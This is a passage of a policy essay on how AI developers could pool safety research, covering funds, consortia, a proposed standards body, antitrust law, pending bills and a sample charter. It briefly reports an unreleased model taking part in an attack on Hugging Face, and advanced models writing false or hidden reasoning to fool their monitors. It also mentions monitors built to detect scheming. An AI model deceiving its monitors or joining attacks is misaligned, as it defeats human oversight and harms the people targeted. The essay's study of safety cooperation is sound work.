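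The tests also came late, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the companies published their results on August 27. They covered only released models, so an exchange on the same terms would not have covered the unreleased prototype that took part in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Companies can test some of their rivals' models without permission. Anthropic (2026) searched for dangerous behavior in simulations with models from six developers, including xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, so anyone can test them. Cooperation matters most for unreleased models, and a government tester can act as a go-between. In 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, announced that its AI Safety Institute would get access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. A tester with access to both companies'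 models can compare them without either company showing its model to the other.

### Common funds

A common fund requires companies to share only money. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund pays independent researchers and has made two rounds of grants.

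In the AI Safety Fund's second round, 11 projects shared more than $5 million, or roughly half a million dollars each. The fund received over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, so it rejected about nine in ten. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without seeing inside the model, and SecureBio to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could cause large-scale harm. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and announced the grants in December 2025, a long time in a field where developers release new models every few months.

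Ten million dollars is also very little. It would have paid for slightly more than two hours of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026.

Britain's AI Security Institute leads a larger fund, the Alignment Project. It started in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. It offered grants of up to £1 million, along with computing power. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in early 2026, when the total reached about £27 million and the first round of grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

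Research funds financed by AI companies support people who can publish freely and have no product to sell. They also avoid most disputes about trade secrets, because the companies reveal nothing. But this secrecy is also their main weakness, because a researcher can't find out why the newest models hide their reasoning if only the developer can examine those models. The funds would achieve more if companies contributed access to models as well as cash.

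### Working together directly

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he compared this to airlines helping each other prevent accidents. Amodei's essay calling for slower development had appeared three days earlier, after this work began.

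The clearest plan to come out of the talks is a standards body, which OpenAI also confirmed that day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information reports that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A standards body can require every company to show that it can control a model, but someone still has to discover how to control one. The plans made public so far do not include a shared laboratory or research budget.

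Companies could cooperate directly on research, starting with a problem that several of them have, such as advanced models that reportedly write false reasoning for the people monitoring them. For example, each company could lend ten researchers to a joint team for six months. The team could design one set of experiments, and each company could run them on its own unreleased models and share the results without handing over the models. If a method worked on more than one company's models, it would be less likely to depend on a quirk of how one company trains.

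Researchers lent to a joint team would inevitably learn about their rivals' models, and each company might not lend its best people. The team therefore needs a problem that every company wants solved more than it wants an advantage over the others.

### A consortium like SEMATECH

American chipmakers faced a similar difficulty in the 1980s, when they were losing customers to Japanese companies. In 1987, 14 of them, including Intel and IBM, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. Members paid about 1% of their chip revenue, within limits, and the Defense Department roughly matched their contributions with $100 million a year.

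SEMATECH first planned to develop better ways of manufacturing chips, but its members did not want to reveal their best methods. It then shifted towards helping the companies that supplied its members with equipment. Every chipmaker needed better machines and could get them this way without giving away its own secrets. Some members were still dissatisfied, and three left in the early 1990s.

American chipmakers had regained the largest share of the world market by 1993. SEMATECH may have helped, but so did a trade agreement with Japan, Japan's economic slump and Intel's success with microprocessors. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that SEMATECH's members cut their total research spending by about 9%, probably because they no longer duplicated each other's work. The consortium stopped taking federal money in 1996 but kept operating.

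An AI consortium could raise far more than the existing funds. If five companies each spent as much on computing as Anthropic does and contributed 1% of that amount, they would raise about $2 billion a year, and a government match would double that. Following SEMATECH's example, the consortium would work on things that every developer needs but none sells, such as software for monitoring agents, secure test environments and chips that are harder to tamper with.

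A similar fall in members' own research spending could be a problem for AI safety. Chipmakers benefited from duplicating less research because they wanted the same results for less money. But if a company paid $400 million to an AI consortium and cut its own safety research by the same amount, total spending on safety research would not grow. Members would have to promise to maintain their own safety spending, and someone would have to check that they did, since companies can easily relabel ordinary product work as safety research.

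SEMATECH's members also had a common rival in Japan. An American AI consortium could unite its members against China in the same way, but doing so might make it harder to reach the agreement with China that a long slowdown would probably require.

### A CERN for AI

The largest proposals would create a central laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could easily afford the equipment alone. It publishes its results and does no military work. The phrase "CERN for AI" has become popular, but people use it for very different plans.

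In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a detailed plan for European governments and close partners to build a laboratory that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and make Europe less dependent on American companies. The laboratory would do its own research and pay outside teams to pursue ambitious projects. The think tank estimated that the laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years.

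Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who co-wrote the 2019 work on cooperation, proposed a broader effort in late 2024, a single civilian project in which many countries and companies would pool their resources to develop advanced AI safely, securely and in the interest of the whole world. The project could have several sites. Existing developers would take part, whereas the European laboratory would compete with them.

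This difference determines how each plan would affect the race. The European laboratory could show that careful development is possible, but it would also be another team trying to reach the frontier. Its founders, like Anthropic's, would have to consider whether its care would make up for any speed it added. It might also fail to catch up, because its budget for three years is roughly what Anthropic now spends on computing in one. Brundage's project could end much of the race if every leading developer joined, but whoever controlled it would then have enormous power. If one important company or country stayed out, the race would continue with fewer competitors.

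A central laboratory could instead study safety without building frontier models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) considers an international AI Safety Project with large budgets and computing resources. Such a project would add less to the race and concentrate less power than a laboratory that built frontier models. But the paper warns that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need them, and that companies might refuse it access to their models. Without access, its researchers would be studying systems that the companies had already replaced.

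Bengio's LawZero falls between these types, since it builds AI but does not have to sell it. Its government funding is enough to test new ideas but not to train models on the scale of the leading companies.

CERN is an imperfect model for a central AI laboratory, which would have to persuade companies to share knowledge they could sell. Physicists compete for prizes, but no company stood to earn billions by finding the Higgs boson first.

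### What companies can safely share

The amount that companies pool matters less than what they pool. The table compares the main candidates.

| What companies share | Main danger | A safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Developers train models to pass the tests | Publish the method but keep the questions secret |
| Incident data | Attackers learn about flaws; companies fear lawsuits | Report to a trusted group first and publish after repairs |
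| Safety techniques | They also make models more capable | Review each result before release |
| Access to models | Theft or copying | Let outsiders run experiments under supervision |
| Computing power | Companies supply less than they promised | Sign a contract for a fixed amount |

Test methods are among the easiest kinds of safety research to share, but sharing even these can speed up progress on capabilities. A difficult test of whether a model can hack a company without help is also a good exercise for training a model to do so. Companies can avoid most of this danger by sharing only the results or by letting a neutral tester keep the tests.

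Incident data should include near misses. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from the formal reports that a law might require after a serious incident. It thinks voluntary channels are better for minor events and early warnings, and that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to new reporting duties. The Forum's members have an interest in lighter reporting rules, but the point is reasonable. If a company learned that a rival's test environment had accidentally been connected to the internet, it could check its own before a model escaped.

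Safety techniques are the hardest case, because some, like training on human ratings, also make models more useful. Even research aimed only at understanding models can help people build stronger ones. Anthropic researchers studied induction heads, parts of a model that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. In 2022 other researchers used a task based on that work to help design H3, a type of language model meant to be more efficient.

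Whether to share such a result depends on how much it would shorten the time left for safety research. Suppose a technique would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, but would also bring dangerous models forward by two months. If safety research is lowering the risk by 0.3 percentage points a month, losing two months adds 0.6 points, so sharing still helps. If research is lowering it by 0.6 points a month, losing two months adds 1.2 points, so sharing does harm. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but researchers can often tell a method for catching deception from one that mainly makes training cheaper.

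Sharing research privately among developers is sometimes a compromise between publishing it and keeping it secret. The online comment about the Forum suggests that executives might let rivals see research on existential risk that they would not want the public to read, because that would embarrass them less. But private sharing would exclude university researchers, and it would not stop a rival from using the research to build a stronger model.

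Computing power is a good contribution for a company that worries about secrecy, because lending it reveals almost nothing about the company's own methods. The drawback is that two teams can't use the same chip at once, as they can with research.

### A possible common agenda

A joint programme also has to choose which problems to work on. Researchers from rival companies, universities and several governments, including people from American and Chinese institutions, drew up the first Singapore Consensus in 2025. It divides technical safety research into assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. If work in one area fails, work in the others may still prevent a disaster.

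The 2025 document also describes areas where competitors gain by working together. Its examples include some ways of verifying what a developer is doing and some risk evaluations, which it compares to the safety information that rival aircraft makers exchange. Most of the examples concern assessment and control rather than how to build a better model, so they are also among the safer things to share.

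It is much easier to agree on a research agenda than on a programme. The consensus does not assign work to particular companies or require anyone to pay for it. Its breadth helped a diverse group support it, but a joint team of a few hundred people would have to leave most of it out. To help prevent extinction, the team might start with detecting models that hide their aims and controlling AI that does research inside a company, because both problems may become urgent before any public release.

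### Too few ideas, or too little enforcement

Putting everyone in one programme could narrow the range of ideas. Suppose five companies try different approaches to alignment, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 67%. Pooling their money behind a single approach would leave them worse off, even if it doubled that approach's chance to 40%. But if all five approaches were versions of one idea that would work either for everyone or for nobody, the chance that any succeeded would be only 20%, and a combined effort with a 40% chance would be better.

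Companies that hire from the same small field and train similar models probably vary less in their approaches to safety research than you would expect from the number of companies. A shared programme can also protect variety by dividing its money, as the Alignment Project did among 60 projects. The objection that pooling research reduces variety is therefore stronger against a central laboratory with one director than against a fund.

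A more serious objection is that companies may already know how to be safer than they are. Anthropic's 2026 break-ins, for example, followed a configuration mistake rather than a gap in research. A joint programme might produce effective safeguards that members don't use because they slow down a product. In such cases, inspections and penalties would do more good than further research.

An inspector could stop a company from building superintelligence but couldn't tell it how to do so safely, because nobody knows how. Enforcement also depends on research, since inspectors have to know which tests reveal a dangerous model. A research programme that developed those tests first would be useful even to people who doubt that it would solve alignment.

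### Starting small

The record so far favors starting with small groups. The Frontier Model Forum took 20 months after its launch to reach a narrow information-sharing agreement among six companies, while OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a single summer. The tasks were different, but the number of companies also matters. Six companies have 15 pairwise relationships to manage instead of one, and each company's lawyers may object to something different.

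Two or three companies could start by repeating the 2025 exchange with unreleased models, perhaps using a government tester. If that went well, they could record near misses in a common format, then lend researchers to a joint team, and finally commit computing power by contract. At each step, the partners could see whether the others had kept their promises before risking more. As soon as its methods worked, the group could invite other companies to join on the same terms.

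A small group can't make the whole industry safe. xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, and the companies most willing to cooperate may need cooperation least. The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier companies outside its membership, which would help spread warnings about attacks but wouldn't oblige those companies to do any safety research.

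Starting small may also be too slow. If developers are close to automating AI research, a plan that takes 20 months for each step could finish after the important decisions have been made. Companies could shorten the plan by preparing contracts for later steps while the first tests are running. Governments could prepare a larger laboratory by securing a site and computing power before every developer has agreed to join.

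## How a joint research programme could be governed

Two or three developers could start sharing safety research with little more than a contract. The contract would have to specify who may join, who pays, who chooses the research, who owns and publishes the results, who can examine rivals' models, and what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

### Members, money and votes

A programme can admit only the companies its founders invite, or any developer that meets published conditions. Founders who invite partners they already trust could start within weeks, but they would leave out the least careful developers and give them grounds to complain about being excluded. Published conditions, such as a minimum level of model capability and consent to inspections, would be fairer and could bring in more of the industry, but they would also let in a company that mainly wanted to learn what its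 rivals know.

Members could pay equal shares or a percentage of what they spend on computing. The table uses invented figures for three companies that share a budget of $650 million a year.

| Yearly computing bill | Equal share | Equal share as a percentage of the bill | Levy of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $217 million | 0.5% | $400 million |
| $20 billion | $217 million | 1.1% | $200 million |
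| $5 billion | $217 million | 4.3% | $50 million |

Equal shares require no confidential figures, but they would discourage small companies from joining. A levy on computing grows as a company trains larger models, so it follows the danger more closely, but members would have to show their accounts to someone, preferably an outside accountant. A levy on revenue would be easier to check, but a company that kept its best models for internal use would pay nothing extra for them.

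If votes were proportional to funding, the largest company in the table would have 62% of them and could decide everything alone. If each company had one vote, the two smaller ones could spend the largest one's money against its wishes. The programme could instead pass a proposal only if most of the companies approve it and those companies together provide more than half of the budget. The largest company could then block a proposal, but it would need the support of at least one other company to pass one.

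### Agenda, ownership and publication

Either the members or a board of independent scientists could choose the research. Members know which problems are appearing in their unreleased models, but they have a reason to favor work that also improves their products. The board would be more willing to choose studies of whether a member's safeguards work, though it might learn about new problems late. As a compromise, members could propose projects and the board could choose among them.

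Each company could own what its employees discover and license it to the others. This is simple unless employees of several companies make a discovery together. The programme could instead own all new results and let everyone use them for free, but members might then withhold their best ideas. Under either arrangement, the companies should record what each of them already owns when it joins, to avoid later disputes.

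How much the programme publishes depends mostly on who can block publication. Suppose five members each object to one result in ten, independently of each other. If any member can veto publication, the programme will suppress 41% of its results. If three members have to object, it will suppress less than 1%. A veto protects trade secrets better than a majority rule, but it leaves outsiders much less to check and use. Results that would help attackers are a special case, because only one member may see the danger. A short delay for review would deal with most of these.

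### Access to models and penalties

A neutral tester could run the same experiment inside each company and report only the results. This protects secrets, but a tester who doesn't know how a company trained its model may misunderstand what the model does. Researchers on loan from rival companies would understand more, but they would also bring more confidential knowledge back to their employers. The programme could bar them from capabilities research for six months after they return, though fewer good researchers would then volunteer.

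Expelling a member that breaks the rules would cut off its access to shared research, but it would also free a careless company from its obligations. Alternatively, each member could pay a deposit and lose it after a serious breach. To deter cheating, the deposit must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. If a company can save $200 million by withholding computing power it promised, and inspectors catch half of such cases, the deposit must be more than $400 million. If a company could gain $20 billion by secretly racing ahead, the deposit would have to exceed $40 billion, which no company is likely to pay. Deposits can therefore make members contribute to research, but they can't stop them from racing ahead.

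### Antitrust law

Agreements between competitors must also comply with antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. Private parties who win an antitrust lawsuit can normally collect three times their losses.

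A promise by several developers to delay new models looks a lot like a limit on output. The developers might argue that competition makes AI dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978 from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful should take the argument to Congress.

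Joint safety research can also break the law if it keeps members from competing on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop them, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A joint programme should therefore set only minimum safety standards, which any member is free to exceed.

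The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues them can recover only actual losses, not three times as much. The act does not give immunity from antitrust law, and it generally doesn't cover restrictions on a member's other research, except those needed to protect the venture's secrets. A contract to study deceptive models together would probably be covered, but a clause that slowed each member's own capabilities research would not.

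The European Union automatically exempts joint research if the partners meet certain conditions. They must generally give each other full access to the results, and they may not stop each other from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint work ends. If the partners are competitors, their combined share of the relevant market must also be no more than 25%, a limit the American act does not have. Three leading AI developers might well exceed that limit, depending on how regulators defined the market. They could still go ahead, but they would have to judge for themselves whether the benefits justified the restrictions, and would risk a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue if they were wrong.

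OpenAI said in September 2026 that companies can cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption. This is probably right for shared tests and warnings. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns, and warnings about jailbreaks are very similar. OpenAI's view is much less convincing for an agreement on the pace of development. Companies that want such an agreement have two safer options. Antitrust law allows them to lobby together for a law that slows everyone. They can also ask the government to sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. The government used this procedure for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

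### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already face many of these choices as they plan their standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would set safety rules instead of running a research programme, but it would also need members, money and a way to deal with rule-breakers.

The plan became public in July 2026, when Hassabis called for an American organization to test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the money should "likely mostly come from industry", because the work would need top technical staff and a lot of computing power.

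The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same reporting, attributes the failure to opposition from the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further.

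Most details of the plan come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. The table separates what is public from what is only reported or still open.

| Part of the plan | Status |
|---|---|
| Work on a self-regulatory body modeled on FINRA | OpenAI has confirmed it |
| Launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 | Reported target |
| Standards for outside testing, incident reports and auditors' qualifications | Reported plan |
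| Common practices to carry out each company's earlier voluntary promises | Reported plan |
| SAFA running its own tests | Under discussion |
| Membership and the definition of a frontier model | Undecided |
| Chief executive, chair and scientific advisers | Names under discussion |
| Powers to punish members | Not set out |

The dispute over testing concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center. CAISI already tests some companies' models, and a June 2026 executive order asks developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Some members of SAFA's working group think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more tests. If both bodies ran tests, a company might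 advertise only the one it passed. The two bodies could avoid this by leaving tests that depend on classified knowledge to CAISI and having SAFA set a common format for reporting all results.

The reported candidates to lead SAFA include Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026. The companies have approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), but 李's sources said nobody had yet contacted some of the others. Christiano is a possible scientific adviser. He sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and advises CAISI, so he would have to stay out of decisions about OpenAI.

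In early December 2026 SAFA was still a plan, with only weeks left to meet the earlier end of its launch target.

### Nuclear power and finance

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shows them to a gathering of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of colleagues. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

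Embarrassment was not always enough to make plants improve. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the utility's board, and the company's top executives left. The industry's own insurer adds further pressure by requiring INPO membership and considering INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

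US law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the American public to belong to FINRA. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members, and expulsion largely puts a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Even these powers don't guarantee good supervision. Neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud before he confessed in 2008, and Madoff had once sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor.

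| | INPO | FINRA | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies have to join? | Yes, in practice, to get insurance | Yes, by law | No |
| Who stands behind the body? | A regulator that can close plants | A regulator that approves its rules | No US regulator with a clear legal power to block models |
| What does a bad result lead to? | Higher premiums and embarrassment | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Nothing specified |
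| Did members compete when it began? | Very little, because most had local monopolies | Yes | Yes, intensely |

AI developers share some of the fear that united the utilities, because a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. But a company that has a smaller accident may just lose customers to a rival. A utility also wouldn't lose customers by telling another how it had prevented a fire, while an AI company that explains how it controls its model may help a competitor sell a model of its own.

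Customers, insurers and suppliers could provide some of the missing pressure. Government agencies could buy AI only from members in good standing, and insurers could charge well-run companies less. Chipmakers could refuse to supply developers that fail an inspection, but an agreement among them to do so might be an illegal boycott. INPO's history suggests that voluntary inspections can find problems quickly, but that a regulator has to be ready to act when a company ignores the findings.

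### Capture, open models and motives

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Safety rules can favor large companies even when nobody intends it. A required assessment costing $10 million would take 0.1% of a $10 billion budget but a fifth of a $50 million one. SAFA could reduce the problem by giving outsiders most of the seats on its board and paying for small developers' assessments. The largest companies would still have a lot of influence, because they would supply most of the money and technical knowledge.

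Developers of open models have a more specific worry, that they might have to follow rules they had no part in writing. 李 reports that SAFA's first assessments would probably not cover Meta or many open-model developers, but that its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. A rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a model after release would in effect exclude open models. The founders could reply that the rule is about safety, since nobody can recall published weights. This reply is convincing only for models with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. SAFA could limit the rule to those models and give open-model developers seats on the board from the start.

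Other critics question the companies' motives. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seem to want to win public favor and set their own safety rules, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI systems that militaries already use to kill people. Anthropic answered that it has called for regulation for several years. If the companies cite SAFA as a reason against binding laws, the critics will have been largely right.

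Someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern without solving the problem. SAFA or a joint research programme could guard against this by setting measurable goals and closing if it failed to meet them.

### Auditors by December 31

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on their first deadlines at a meeting on December 3 with the government's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Among other things, the controls should prevent models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", in the White House's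 words (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

Minimum standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. All the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

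SAFA is supposed to set qualifications for auditors, but the companies have to hire auditors before SAFA is likely to be running. An auditor that depends on one company for its fees also has a reason to be lenient. A joint programme could help by paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them to companies at random.

### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would replace voluntary arrangements with law. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

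| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Main condition | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | A Democratic senator | A House Democrat |

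The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the most relevant to a company that puts survival first. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Because the government would set the limit, companies that obeyed it would not need a private agreement that might break antitrust law. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This could give insurers a reason to demand good safety practices, as they do in nuclear power.

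The act's main weakness is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028. Voluntary standards could fill the gap, and the government could later adopt those that worked.

None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, so California's 2025 frontier AI law would continue to apply. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere too. A joint programme would therefore have to satisfy several governments. It could save its members work by designing one test report that all those governments accept.

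### Chinese developers

Chinese developers could take part in some of the work, but probably not as full members at first. An American company may need an export license to share unpublished technical details with a Chinese one, but generally doesn't need one to share published research. Trust is also low, since American developers accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation.

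Nuclear power again offers a precedent. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and engineers began visiting each other's plants. The comparison has limits, because a method that makes AI agents more reliable could help a rival company or army, whereas a safer Soviet reactor did not threaten American utilities.

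The least risky form of cooperation is to publish a test that each developer runs itself, but other countries would then have to trust the results. To build that trust, American and Chinese teams could first run the test on the same open model, perhaps in Singapore, and find out why their scores differ. They could then apply it to their own unreleased models and exchange only the findings. Sharing warnings about near misses would also be a good early step, because a warning can be useful without revealing how a company trained its model.

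### A sample charter

The following charter is for a programme that three developers could start together. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The programme studies how to detect models that hide their aims and how to control AI agents that do research inside a company. It does not train frontier models.
2. Any developer above a published level of capability may join if it accepts inspections. Universities and smaller developers, including those that publish model weights, may join without paying.
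3. Each full member contributes 1% of its yearly computing bill, at least half of it as computing power. An outside accountant checks the amounts. Members may not cut their own safety research below its level in the year before they joined.
4. A board of seven chooses the projects. Full members elect two directors, and those who join without paying elect one. The other four have no financial interest in any AI company, and after the first year they choose their own successors. The board reserves a fifth of the budget for approaches that no member is already trying.
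5. Members keep what they owned when they joined. The programme owns new results, and anyone may use them for safety work without charge.
6. The programme publishes results within 90 days unless five directors agree that publication would help attackers or greatly speed up capabilities research. The board reconsiders each secret result every six months.
7. Researchers run experiments inside the company that owns the model. They share findings, but not weights, training methods or release plans. Staff on loan may not do capabilities research for six months after they return.
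8. Members report serious incidents and near misses to the programme's director within three days. The director warns other developers at once and publishes an account after repairs.
9. Each full member deposits two and a half times its yearly contribution, and loses the deposit if an independent arbitrator finds a serious breach. The programme publishes the finding.
10. Members do not use the programme to discuss prices, customers or the pace of their own capabilities research. They notify the US antitrust authorities within 90 days of signing, and their lawyers check the agreement against EU rules. If a government limits the pace of development, the programme may help it check compliance.
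11. Developers in any country may use the published tests. Joint experiments with Chinese developers require any licenses that either government demands, and take place in a third country.
12. The programme ends after three years unless outside reviewers find that members have used its results to make their most capable models safer.
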